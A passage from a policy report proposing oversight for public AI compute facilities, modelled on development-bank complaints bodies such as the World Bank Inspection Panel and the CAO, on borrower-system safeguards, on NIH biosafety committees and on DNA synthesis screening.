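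Microsoft presumably had records of the storage before the journalists called, but the amount of data stored does not show whose voices are in the files. Once outsiders explained what to look for, the company could confirm part of the story within weeks. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere by then.

The case concerns surveillance rather than the training of a dangerous model, but it gives a facility good reason to keep usage records for years after a project ends. A log that looks ordinary today could help an investigator who later learns from someone else that a model caused harm. The facility also needs a way for people to report such harm.

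### What monitoring costs users

Close checks take users' time and can also expose confidential information. Start-ups may have valuable data to protect, as the Polish one did. An academic team could lose credit for a discovery if others learned of it before the team published. Medical researchers may have promised a hospital that only named people will see patient records.

The best-qualified reviewer is often a competitor, because few other people understand the work. A facility could let teams object to particular reviewers, require secrecy agreements, and let reviewers see the data only on the facility's machines. For a medical model, it could test the model without examining the medical records. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder to find a reviewer quickly.

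Isambard-AI's terms already let the University of Bristol ask users for information about their "Material" to verify that they are following the terms. "Material" covers the software and data users bring and any results they get from them, so it would probably include a trained model. The university may also share details of the project or the material with UKRI. If a commitment plan became part of the terms, the university could use this right to request information to check whether users were following it. But it is unclear whether the right would also let the university test a model.

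Identity checks and records of GPU-hours barely intrude on users' privacy, so a facility can use them for every project. Users with high-risk projects should know before they apply that the facility may also inspect their data and test their models.

### Public facilities and commercial clouds

Commercial cloud providers have little reason to ask what their customers are doing. They sell privacy along with computing time, and they may have far too many customers to question them all. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask the largest AI customers to declare what they are running, then check the declarations against power use and other signals.

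A public facility already has such a declaration, because every team has to describe its project to get an allocation. If a team that applied to run an existing model starts using hundreds of chips in the pattern of a large training run, staff can see the mismatch and ask about it. Staff also have fewer users to watch.

Large cloud providers have more engineers than public facilities do, and more data on what normal use looks like. Public facilities would probably need to pool their records to build equally good detection tools. They would also need to cooperate to notice a team that trains part of a model on one public machine and the rest on another.

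In the American NAIRR, this cooperation would have to start within a single project, because the operations centre will handle access while the suppliers hold the usage records. Neither could compare a project's stated purpose with what it ran unless they shared information.

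## Would an independent complaints body help?

A complaints body gives outsiders, like those who warned the World Bank about Uganda and Tanzania, a regular way to report what they know, and someone other than the project's managers must investigate. The World Bank created the first such body, the Inspection Panel, after the Narmada dam, and other development banks followed. These bodies have helped some people, but most complaints have led to no recorded remedy, and in June 2026 a World Bank Group board rejected one body's central finding.

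### How a complaint moves through the Inspection Panel

The Panel has three members, who each serve a single five-year term and may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards. They investigate the Bank, not the borrower. Under the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), they ask whether people suffered harm, wholly or partly, because the Bank seriously failed to follow its own rules. The Bank can break those rules by failing to make a borrower keep its promises.

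Suppose the reservoir behind a Bank-financed dam ruins the fishing in a village that the planners overlooked. Any two villagers can complain, and the Panel will keep their names confidential if they ask. A local organisation can complain for them, but a foreign one needs approval from the Bank's board. The board can also request an investigation. The villagers can complain from the time the Bank is considering the dam until 15 months after the loan closes.

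The villagers must then pass an admissibility test. They have to describe the harm and connect it to the dam and to something the Bank did or failed to do. They must also have raised the problem with the Bank's managers and been dissatisfied with the result, according to the Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*.

If the complaint passes, the Panel registers it and the managers respond. The Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends for or against an investigation. The board must approve any investigation, and the Panel's recommendation is approved if no director objects. In April 2026 the board accepted the Panel's advice to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel's *News*.

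After the board approves an investigation, a separate Dispute Resolution Service offers to mediate between the villagers and the borrower. Talks can last a year, or 18 months at most. If either side declines, or the talks fail, the Panel investigates and reports its findings to the board.

The Panel cannot recommend a remedy. If it finds a breach, the Bank's managers write an action plan, which might promise the villagers new boats or another source of income, and the board approves it. The managers then report on their own progress twice a year, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). Since 2020 the Panel has been able to check a plan itself in some cases, such as those where villagers face retaliation, if the board approves each check.

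### How the CAO differs

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which opened in 1999, hears complaints about the IFC and about MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurer of foreign investments. The World Bank Group Task Force, which the boards hired to advise on merging the two complaints bodies, showed in its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) that their powers differ a good deal.

| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
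|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Two or more affected people | One affected person, with limits on individual job complaints |
| Contact with management first | Required | Complainants describe any attempt or explain why they made none |
| What to allege | Harm and a failure by the Bank | Harm |
| Who approves an investigation | The board | The head of the CAO |
| Can it start an inquiry itself? | No | Yes, for severe harm, risk of reprisals or systemic problems |
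| Can it recommend remedies? | No | Yes |
| Can it monitor the action plan? | Only with the board's approval in each case | Yes |
| Budget, fiscal year 2026 | $5.4 million | $15.2 million |
| Open cases, fiscal year 2026 | 10 | 46 |

The CAO also mediates, which partly explains its larger budget. Complainants can choose mediation before anyone has decided whether the IFC broke a rule. The CAO has started only eight compliance cases itself since 2008, but one was the inquiry into abuse at the Bridge schools.

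Neither body hears many cases. The Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, about six a year, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). By its 25th anniversary, it had received 128 and was conducting its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. The CAO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports more than 235 cases since 1999. The CAO worked on 63 of them in the year to June 2025 and closed 18, five of them after the parties carried out a mediated agreement.

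### How often complaints lead to remedy

In the largest study of results, Accountability Counsel reviewed all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 bodies through 2022 and searched public documents for commitments, meaning promises by a bank or its client to repair or prevent harm. It also held 45 interviews about 25 complaints. Of the 1,796 closed complaints in the main analysis, 255 led to a commitment, and 174 led to at least one that was completed.

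Complaints bodies reject many complaints at the start as ineligible. Accountability Counsel found that 46% of eligible complaints led to a commitment and 31% to a completed commitment. The study elsewhere gives the second figure as 43%, perhaps from counting merged complaints separately. More than 80% of complaints that finished mediation or an investigation produced a commitment. An earlier mapping, *Charting the path of every single complaint* (Tsutsui, 2024), also found that complaints faced high barriers to entry but had good prospects once past them.

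Mediation and investigation produced different kinds of remedy. Mediation led to 50 of the 69 promises of cash compensation, while investigations led to 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures. A family that has lost its land may therefore do better by negotiating, although an investigation may do more to protect people affected by later projects.

The Panel's completion record seems better than the CAO's (284 of 412 commitments, compared with 277 of 553), but most of the Panel's figures come from the Bank's managers. After a geothermal project in Kenya displaced a Maasai community, the managers reported that they had completed every action, including building five more houses. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed homes and that the new houses were inadequate.

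The CAO checks action plans itself and reports less favorable figures. IFC and MIGA managers included 88% of its recommendations in their plans but have so far fully carried out only 17% of the project-level commitments. Some of those plans are recent, so the 17% figure should rise.

The study can't show what would have happened if nobody had complained, and it leaves out solutions people reached outside the formal process. Most of the people interviewed had help from a campaign group, so others may have fared worse. Accountability Counsel is itself a campaign group with a stake in the findings, but it took its figures largely from documents that the banks and their complaints bodies wrote, which may make the results look better than they were. Although nobody had fully repaired the harm, most interviewees said they would complain again, partly because they had few alternatives.

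Zvobgo and Graham (2020) take a more hopeful view of the Panel in *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*. The Panel cannot withhold money itself, but the Bank can, unlike most human rights bodies, so a complaint that persuades the Bank's board can have a real effect.

### Why so few people complain

The World Bank Group Task Force held about a hundred meetings, reviewed nine cases and compared the World Bank Group's bodies with those of four other development banks. It concluded that the Group's bodies were "operating effectively" overall and that no crisis required a merger. This was a qualitative judgment based partly on the members' own experience, not a formal evaluation.

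The task force was more critical of access. Borrowers don't have to tell people that the Panel exists, and IFC clients don't have to mention the CAO. A villager may not know that the World Bank is paying for a dam. Those who find out may struggle to read the instructions, get online or choose between several complaints offices.

The task force proposed a single website and simpler eligibility tests to make complaining easier. Complainants would describe the harm without having to allege that the Bank broke a rule, and could explain why they had not approached its managers, for example because they feared retaliation. The Panel worried that easier access would bring it too many cases. The task force disagreed, pointing out that the Bank's ordinary grievance service already handles many complaints.

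### Going to court instead

People harmed by a project have also tried to sue. In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat. Farmers and fishers complained that the plant had damaged their water, air and fishing grounds. The CAO found that the IFC had supervised the project poorly, but the IFC did not provide the remedy the farmers and fishers wanted. In 2015 they sued the IFC in Washington.

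The IFC argued that it was completely immune from lawsuits. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which was nearly absolute at the time. Congress has since let people sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today.

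The ruling allowed the case to continue, but to use the commercial exception, the plaintiffs had to base their suit on commercial activity in the United States, and they pointed to the IFC's decisions in Washington. A district court ruled in 2020 that the case was mainly about harmful conduct in India, and an appeals court agreed in 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022, so no court ever ruled on whether the IFC had been negligent.

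For most people harmed by an IFC project, the CAO therefore remains a more realistic option than an American court. The World Bank Group Task Force credits the complaints bodies with helping support the lenders' legal immunity. A lender can more easily defend its immunity if people have another place to take their complaints.

A university that runs a supercomputer has no comparable immunity, so someone harmed by a model might sue it in an ordinary court. That person would still have to prove that the university's carelessness caused the harm. A court might well blame whoever misused the model, just as the American courts focused on what happened at the plant rather than on the lender's supervision.

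### The merger and the Cambodian decision

On June 8, 2026, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one body under a single head. The World Bank Group (2026) announced the decision the next day and promised that the new body would be independent of management and easier to use. It said the existing bodies would keep working under their own rules until the new one was ready, and that "no active or pending cases" would be affected.

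Campaigners had asked the boards to wait, warning in Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026) that the plan could end the Panel as an independent investigator. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the task force's final advice became public only after the vote, and the new body's policy still had to be written. There was still a reasonable case for a merger, because the task force had found that no other development bank keeps separate bodies for public and private projects, and because villagers may not know which kind of project is affecting them.

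Two weeks later, the IFC's board decided the CAO's case on microfinance (small loans to poor people) in Cambodia. Eighteen borrowers had complained in 2022 about six lenders the IFC had invested in. The CAO found that the IFC had failed to follow its own policy when vetting and supervising these investments. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) lists the harms as lost land and livelihoods, hunger, a higher risk of suicide and threats of retaliation.

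According to ICIJ (2026), the IFC's managers replied that the policies the CAO cited did not apply to microfinance, so the investigation was outside the CAO's remit. They treated aggressive selling and debt collection as a separate subject, financial consumer protection. They also stressed the benefits of small loans. IFC's *Management Report* (2026) says IFC financing helps about 400,000 Cambodian businesses a year get credit.

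The board sided with the managers on June 23, declaring that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). But it also approved a special action plan "to address the harms faced by the 18 complainants". The IFC will hire someone to help them seek easier repayment terms and use Cambodia's existing complaint services. It will also support a national financial ombudsman and better certification for about 65,000 loan officers.

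Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned on June 25, effective August 1. *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026) linked the resignation to the board's decision. Ferretti's term was due to end in mid-2026 anyway, so the resignation was more a protest than an early exit.

On July 6 the CAO (2026) announced that the board had ordered it to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and accept no new ones while the board discussed the policy. It listed ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda. The CAO would also ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they wanted the same help as the first 18, without an investigation. The promise that no pending cases would suffer was about the merger, but that may not reassure people whose cases are suspended.

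Critics called the board's decision unprecedented. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) contrasts the decision with the CAO's report, which found extensive harm directly related to the IFC's breaches. The Bank Information Center objected that the board had freed managers from any duty to write a plan for repairing the harm. The special plan offers the complainants some help, but as an exception, so the next group of borrowers cannot count on it. In a statement published by Both ENDS, campaign groups complained that the board had cleared the IFC without any evidence.

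The board has a fair point that investigators should not create duties that nobody agreed to. When it updates the IFC's standards, it plans to consider whether the policy should cover consumer protection. But it could have settled the question much sooner. The board was already reviewing the CAO's decision to investigate in July 2023, according to the Business &amp; Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). The investigation went ahead, and the borrowers waited almost three more years to hear that the policy did not protect them. A complaints body loses much of its value if the institution under investigation can decide what a rule means after seeing the findings.

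### Who could complain about a model

People living near a public computing centre could use a complaints body much as villagers near a dam do, because they know where the noise comes from and who runs the building. People harmed by a model trained there would often find it harder to use one.

If a model trained on hospital records leaked a patient's diagnosis, the patient could at least name the hospital, which presumably knows which team received the records. The CAO's approach would suit this case well, since one person could complain and try mediation first. The team might agree to retrain the model without that patient's record.

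A rejected job applicant has less information. The employer may have bought its screening tool from a company that adapted a published model, and the applicant may not know that any model was involved. An engineered virus could harm almost anyone. The Panel accepts complaints about likely as well as actual harm, but only from people who say the project directly affects them and who live in the country where it is located. A facility would need to drop the residency requirement, because its models can hurt people anywhere.

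The Panel's deadline would not fit either. An allocation may last three months, while people can go on using the model for years. A time limit of 15 months from the end of the allocation could run out before anyone was hurt. It would make more sense to count from when someone could reasonably have discovered the harm.

### Tracing harm to one allocation

The job applicant would have to prove that the employer used a particular tool, that the tool contained a particular model, and that a particular allocation helped train that model. If the applicant has an even chance of proving each link after proving the one before, the chance of proving all three is one in eight. These odds are invented, but they show why a complaints body should not leave the tracing to the complainant.

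A facility could make the last link much easier to prove by publishing a list of finished models with the project that produced each one, and by requiring teams to name the facility and the complaints body wherever they publish a model. Naming the complaints body would also avoid the Panel's problem that affected people may never hear of it. The facility could keep a digital fingerprint of each finished file, but this would identify only exact copies. If somebody had adapted the model, investigators could compare the adapted weights with the original ones, since a lightly adapted model usually stays numerically close to the original. They would need a copy of both models, and the company that sells the screening tool might refuse to provide its version.

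Even a proven link would not settle who was to blame. Suppose a company trained a language model on its own machines, and a team later used 290 hours of public computing time to adapt it to chemistry. The public machine supplied a tiny share of the total compute, but the adaptation may have added the dangerous knowledge. Rather than assign blame by share of compute, it would be fairer to ask whether the harm would have occurred if the facility and the team had followed the conditions. The Panel similarly considers whether a breach by the Bank contributed to the harm.

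### Complaints from researchers, staff and the public

The people best placed to spot a dangerous model may not be the ones it harms. A biosecurity researcher might test the published plastic-enzyme model and find that it predicts how to make a human virus more infectious. A doctoral student on the team might know that the professor skipped a test. Neither could complain to the Panel on their own behalf, because the project hasn't harmed them.

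| Complainant | What they can contribute | Main difficulty | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person harmed | Evidence of the harm | May not know which model caused it | Describe the harm |
| Independent researcher | Test results | Publishing them could help someone misuse the model | Identify a specific danger or breach, in confidence |
| Team member or facility staff | Knowledge of missed tests or false reports | Retaliation | Identify a specific breach, in confidence |
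| Member of the public | News or a tip from elsewhere | Many similar or weak complaints | Provide credible information |

People who have suffered harm should not have to say which rule was broken, because they cannot see the commitment plan or the test results. The complaints body can reasonably ask more of a researcher or staff member, who may know the rules and has no injury to describe. Otherwise a rival could delay a project just by declaring it dangerous.

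Confidentiality would do little to protect a student on a team of six, because the professor could probably guess who had complained. The body could open an inquiry in its own name, as the CAO may do when potential complainants risk reprisals. It could also check a random selection of projects each year, so an inquiry would not prove that somebody had complained.

Anyone should be able to send the complaints body information, but not everyone needs a right to an investigation. The Panel receives six complaints a year, so open access might be manageable. But a body for AI computing might receive many more, because thousands of artists could complain online about one image model far more easily than two villagers can complain about a dam. The body could treat such complaints as a single case.

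### Reviewing the facility's conduct

A complaints body for public compute could follow the Panel's example and investigate the facility itself. In the plastic-enzyme project, it would check whether staff had assigned the right risk class, confirmed that the data contained no human viruses, and released the last 500,000 GPU-hours only after the model passed its tests. It should be able to answer most of these questions from the facility's records, even if the team has left and taken the weights with it. The investigation could begin before anyone was injured and would not require tracing the model across the internet.

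This approach would also put pressure on the people who decide whether to enforce a condition, whereas investigating only the team could leave those people's habits unchanged. But the body would need the team's cooperation to find out about work on private machines. It also could not punish a researcher who had deceived careful staff, so the facility would have to deal with that researcher under its own terms.

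The body would also need safety rules to apply, and the main facilities' user terms do not yet provide them. To avoid a dispute like the Cambodian one, the body could rule early on any doubt about what a rule covers, and the facility's board would have a month to overturn that ruling. After that, the board could change the rule for future projects but not for the case under investigation.

The complaints body should publish its findings before a facility's funders decide whether to accept them. In the Cambodian case, the CAO's report came out a day after the board had rejected its conclusion. ICIJ reviewed an earlier draft that described problems at the lenders in far more detail than the version the board received. Funders could still reject a finding after the public had read it, but they would have to explain why. The body could leave details that might help someone build a weapon out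 of the published report and give them to the funders separately.

Speed matters more for compute than for loans. An 18-month mediation would outlast even the twelve-month European allocations. The complaints body should therefore be able to ask the facility to delay the next instalment of hours for, say, ten working days while it checks a credible warning. A longer delay would require the body to show evidence of a serious risk, because a start-up could run out of money while waiting.

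A single facility would probably receive too few complaints to keep investigators busy, so several facilities could share one complaints body. The World Bank Group Task Force reports that the African Development Bank's complaints body had a budget of $0.9 million for fiscal year 2026 and 24 open cases. At $3 per GPU-hour, that budget would buy 300,000 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on all 30,324 GPUs that EuroHPC JU counted early in 2026. AI specialists may cost more than the African bank's staff, but even several times that budget would be a small part of the network's costs.

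## Should the facility write its own rules or rely on others?

A complaints body can hold a facility only to rules that exist, but the facility does not have to write them all itself. It could accept the rules of its users' universities or of another facility, or leave the matter to general law. Development banks have tried similar approaches for two decades. They began by accepting some borrowers' own laws and institutions (called "borrower systems") and later agreed to accept one another's rules.

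### The World Bank's pilot

The World Bank started a pilot in 2005 that used borrowers' own systems. Its managers hoped that governments would take more care over rules they had made themselves, and that any improvement in a country's institutions would outlast the loan. They also expected to save money, since one review of a country's system might serve many projects. Fairness was another reason, since the Bank's safeguards took precedence over borrowers' national laws, and governments often had to report under both.

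*Sustainable Development and the Use of Borrowing State Frameworks* (de Moerloose, 2018) describes the pilot's two tests. For "equivalence", Bank staff checked whether the country's rules were designed to meet the objectives of each safeguard. For "acceptability", they checked whether the country applied those rules in practice and had the staff to do so. A government whose rules fell short could promise to fill the gap before the relevant work began. The loan contract then included both that promise and the national rules the Bank was relying on.

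By the end of 2009 the Bank had begun 15 pilots, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. It had mostly chosen places whose environmental rules were already close to its own. The evaluators found no country whose social safeguards matched the Bank's. One common obstacle was that the Bank requires help for displaced people who have no legal right to their land, and many governments refuse to provide it. The first phase tested the resettlement policy only once, on a project in Jamaica that turned out to displace nobody.

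The savings never came, because the Bank insisted on a new review for each project, even in the same country. De Moerloose cites a Bank estimate that the reviews added an average of $104,000 to its costs. Governments had also expected to take over responsibility for safeguards, but the Bank said it had never intended to hand it over. China, with one of the best safeguard records of any borrower, declined to take part.

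The evaluators found that the Bank had made countries meet its own standard, rather than accepting weak national rules to speed up lending, as campaigners had feared. This protected the safeguards, but it also meant that the pilot was hardly used.

The Bank made more progress on resettlement with the systems of state-owned companies in Brazil, India and South Africa than it had with national laws. This suggests that a compute facility should approve particular universities rather than rely on the laws of the countries they are in. It should also approve them for several years at a time. A separate review for the plastic-enzyme project would cost $104,000, more than two-thirds of the project's estimated $150,000 safety budget. If one review covered ten projects, it would cost about $10,000 per project.

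The two tests would carry over quite easily. The facility would first ask whether the university's rules require anyone to consider what a finished model could do. It would then ask for evidence that the responsible committee has the right experts and has sometimes said no. If the committee had no biosecurity specialist, the facility could accept its review on condition that the university hired one.

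### A power station in South Africa

The largest loan the World Bank had ever made also relied on a borrower's system. In April 2010 it approved $3.75 billion for Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, mainly to build the Medupi coal-fired power station. Nearby residents complained that the plant would pollute their air and use scarce water.

The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Inspection Panel Investigation Report* concluded that the Bank's decision to rely on South African law was broadly well founded, but found three gaps. When Eskom assessed the Medupi plant, the law did not require it to study the combined effects of Medupi and its neighbours, which included another power station. The law also did not require an independent panel of experts for such a risky project. And the Bank had not properly checked whether provincial and local officials could do the monitoring that the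 national system left to them.

The Bank agreed to monitor the project until 2022, which the World Bank (2012) called an exceptional step. By then Eskom was supposed to have fitted equipment to remove sulphur dioxide from the plant's exhaust. The equipment was a condition of the loan, but in March 2026 *Eskom says delayed Medupi FGD report to be submitted to Minister* (Creamer, 2026) reported that Eskom was still studying whether to install it. The government had exempted Medupi from South Africa's sulphur limit until 2030.

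Eskom may have a case for its exemption, since it put the capital cost of the only technology that meets the limit at 56 billion rand, and its draft study valued the health benefits at less than the cost. But Eskom is not a neutral judge, and the government that granted the exemption also owns the company. A facility that relies on a university's rules faces the same risk on a smaller scale, since the university can relax its own policy when a prominent professor finds it inconvenient. Copying the relevant parts of that policy into the commitment plan, as the Bank's pilot did with national rules, would at least keep them binding for that project.

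### A looser test since 2018

The World Bank's current framework gives borrowers more flexibility. A government can propose using parts of its own system if they would address the project's risks and achieve objectives "materially consistent" with the Bank's standards. In principle, this lets a country reach the same result by different steps.

Passoni, Rosenbaum and Vermunt's *Empowering the Inspection Panel*, written while the framework was still a draft, set out the arguments on each side. Detailed rules can become a bureaucratic exercise in which each step matters more than the result. Broad principles leave room for local solutions, but they also make it easier to accept a weak system as consistent. The Bretton Woods Project's *Civil society apprehensive as World Bank launches new Environmental and Social Framework* (2018) reported doubts about whether the Bank could judge national systems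 well enough to apply the test. EarthRights' *World Bank’s New Environmental and Social Framework is a Huge Step Backward* objected that borrowers would assess their own projects despite weak capacity, conflicts of interest and even corruption.

So far there is little sign that development banks are rushing to use their new freedom to rely on borrowers' systems. Getzel and Humphrey (2024), in *Streamlining MDB environmental, social and procurement safeguards while maintaining high standards*, found bank staff reluctant to rely on national systems even where policy allows it, because they know how sensitive shareholders are about safeguards. The Asian Development Bank had approved national safeguards only once in ten years, in India. The New Development Bank, by contrast, treats the use of borrower systems as a defining feature, and in 2026 its evaluators began planning a study of the results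 (*Approach paper ESR on Use of Country Systems*, 2026). The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's plan for reviewing that bank's framework, *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), still lists how far the approach can grow as an open question.

### One lender's rules for two lenders

Two banks that finance the same project may each require their own studies and reports. In February 2025 the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank agreed that, on selected public projects, one bank would lead and its rules would apply from design to final evaluation. The World Bank (2025) said this would save borrowers time and money. The trial lasts four years, and the banks announced the first two projects, both in the Pacific, in December 2025. In July 2026 the World Bank made a similar agreement with the Inter-American Development Bank. The World Bank (2026) expects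 this agreement to help small and fragile states in particular.

Relying on another lender's rules is easier to defend than relying on a borrower's, since both lenders have serious safeguards and neither is judging its own project. Campaigners still opposed the World Bank and Asian Development Bank's plan to do this, arguing that a bank's duty to prevent and repair harm "cannot be delegated" (Chadwick, 2025, *World Bank, Asian Development Bank under fire for mutual reliance plan*).

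The details give some support to both sides. The World Bank and the Inter-American bank excluded projects involving four subjects on which their rules differ, including the minimum working age and Indigenous land titles. But the Bank Information Center's *Did the World Bank and IDB address civil society’s concerns* points out that the banks' own staff compared the rules. The Inter-American bank's formal duty to respond to reprisals against critics lapses when the World Bank leads. The second lender cannot demand corrections, and people harmed can use only the lead lender's complaints body. The banks plan to judge the trial by measures such as processing time and client satisfaction, but they do not yet have a measure of the effects on people or the environment.

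Compute facilities could use the same arrangement for a team with hours on two European machines. The facility that grants more hours might lead the review, and the other would accept the result. Where their rules differ, such as on publishing weights, they would have to agree on a common rule in advance or exclude the projects affected. The second facility should also keep the right to withhold its own hours. Otherwise teams would have good reason to seek most of their hours from whichever facility had the least demanding review.

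### What university committees review

Empire AI leaves research ethics to its ten member institutions, so one machine could be subject to ten different standards. It publishes a "broader impact statement" for each project, according to Harrison, but its terms do not require anyone to act on the statement.

Most university ethics committees would have little reason to review the enzyme model, because they exist mainly to protect people who take part in research. American committees follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which defines a "human subject" as a living person whom researchers study directly or whose identifiable private information they use. A model trained on protein and genome sequences from public databases normally has no such subjects, so the committee might never see it.

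Even a project with human subjects gets only a partial review. Under the Common Rule, committees are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge as risks of the research. For a model trained on hospital records, the committee would look at the privacy of those patients but would not normally ask whether the finished model might give bad advice to other patients.

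A university can fill this gap. Stanford began requiring applicants for certain AI grants to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of researchers from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, and applicants cannot get the money until the process is complete. The panel read 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the applicants said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. Still, the process is close to what a compute facility would need, and it did not seem to drive applicants away.

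### Whether the law fills the gap

The new AI laws mostly apply to models much larger than any a public facility's users are likely to train. The table compares the laws' thresholds with the enzyme team's allocation of about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, assuming the same amount of work per GPU-hour.

| Law | What brings a model under it | GPU-hours needed | Enzyme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | As a guide, more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | 69,000 | Enough compute, but the wrong kind of output |
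| EU, models with "systemic risk" | A general-purpose model, normally above 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | About a seventh of the compute, and not general-purpose |
| California, frontier models | A broadly adaptable model above 10^26 operations | 69 million | About 1.4% of the compute, and not broadly adaptable |

The European Commission set the first threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. It is low enough to matter to users of public compute, since a European award of 50,000 GPU-hours would fall just short of it. But a model that designs proteins is outside the category however much compute it uses, because it cannot generate text, speech or images.

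If the team instead used its million hours to train a language model and offered it in the EU, it would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Publishing the weights under an open licence would remove most of the documentation duty. None of these duties requires testing the model for dangerous abilities, and the Act's research exemption could free an academic team from all of them.

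Almost no public user could reach California's threshold. Doing so would take about a year and a half of Isambard-AI's full capacity, worth more than $200 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

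If a large university and a start-up both trained models above California's compute threshold, the revenue test would put heavier duties on the university, even if the start-up's model were more dangerous. Many large universities take in well over $500 million a year, while a start-up with a free allocation of public compute takes in almost nothing. In practice, neither uses enough compute to reach the threshold.

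People who adapt existing models also fall outside the California and EU rules. California's duties apply to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. The EU guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. A team that used 290 GPU-hours to adapt a large published model to chemistry would be far below both thresholds.

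California's legislators deliberately left smaller developers out of the law. They wrote in its findings that they wanted to avoid burdening these companies, and that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A facility that relied on this law now would be relying on rules that don't yet cover its users.

The EU regulates some uses of AI whatever the model's size. A start-up that trains a model to screen job applicants, for example, will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But the EU has postponed these duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028. Until these duties apply, a facility's own terms could require at least a test for discrimination.

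So neither the EU's model rules nor the American state laws would require the enzyme team to check its model for dangerous abilities today. Data protection, export control and criminal law still apply to the team, but they do not generally require anyone to test a model before publishing it.

### Biosafety rules attached to research money

The closest precedent outside lending comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. After a voluntary pause and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to follow them to receive NIH funding.

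The guidelines sort experiments by risk. Some need approval from the NIH, and many others need approval from the university's biosafety committee before they begin. A third group may start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and the safest are exempt. Each committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. The NIH relaxed many of the original limits within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

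The condition covers much more than a loan safeguard does. If a university takes NIH money for any research of this kind, the guidelines apply to all such research there, including work that a company pays for. A public compute facility could apply the same rule to stop a team from following the rules on the public machine and doing its riskiest training elsewhere in the same university. This would be a heavier demand, closer to a policy condition, and it would not cover a company that takes no public money. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed this gap locally by making the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private firms.

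Enforcement has relied heavily on the institutions. They register their committees with NIH each year and must report accidents and serious violations. NIH can suspend or end funding, and its staff visit some institutions, mainly to give advice. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. It found that some committees rarely met and others could not produce useful records.

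The same group helped expose a worse failure at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not tell the federal authorities for more than a year. A separate law on dangerous pathogens required it to report the infection, so a legal obligation was not enough either. The government suspended the university's research on such pathogens in 2007, and the university paid $1 million the following year.

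Universities sometimes act against their own staff. The University of Wisconsin barred a professor from laboratory work for five years after unapproved experiments with drug-resistant bacteria. But outsiders could rarely see how the committees worked. NIH has required institutions to post committee minutes online only since June 2025, almost half a century after it first relied on them. A compute facility that accepts a university's review could require the university to publish minutes from the start, with dangerous details removed.

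Since the enzyme model involves only data, these committees would not have to review it either. A 2024 federal policy on dangerous pathogen research encouraged but did not require universities to watch for computer models that could help design such pathogens. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

To test its enzymes, the team will probably order custom DNA from a company. Someone who wanted to build a virus from a model's design might do the same, so the order is a good point for a second check. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The condition used public purchasing to influence private suppliers, much as a facility might use free GPU-hours.

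Trump's May 2025 executive order also required the White House science office to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, but the new version had still not appeared by early 2026. A Senate bill introduced around that time would legally require suppliers to screen orders, whoever pays for them. Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but a careless one could still fill an order that others refused.

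If a compute facility had only told its users in 2024 to follow the federal framework, a year later its rule would have relied on a text awaiting replacement. The facility could avoid this by stating in the commitment plan itself that the team buys DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer.
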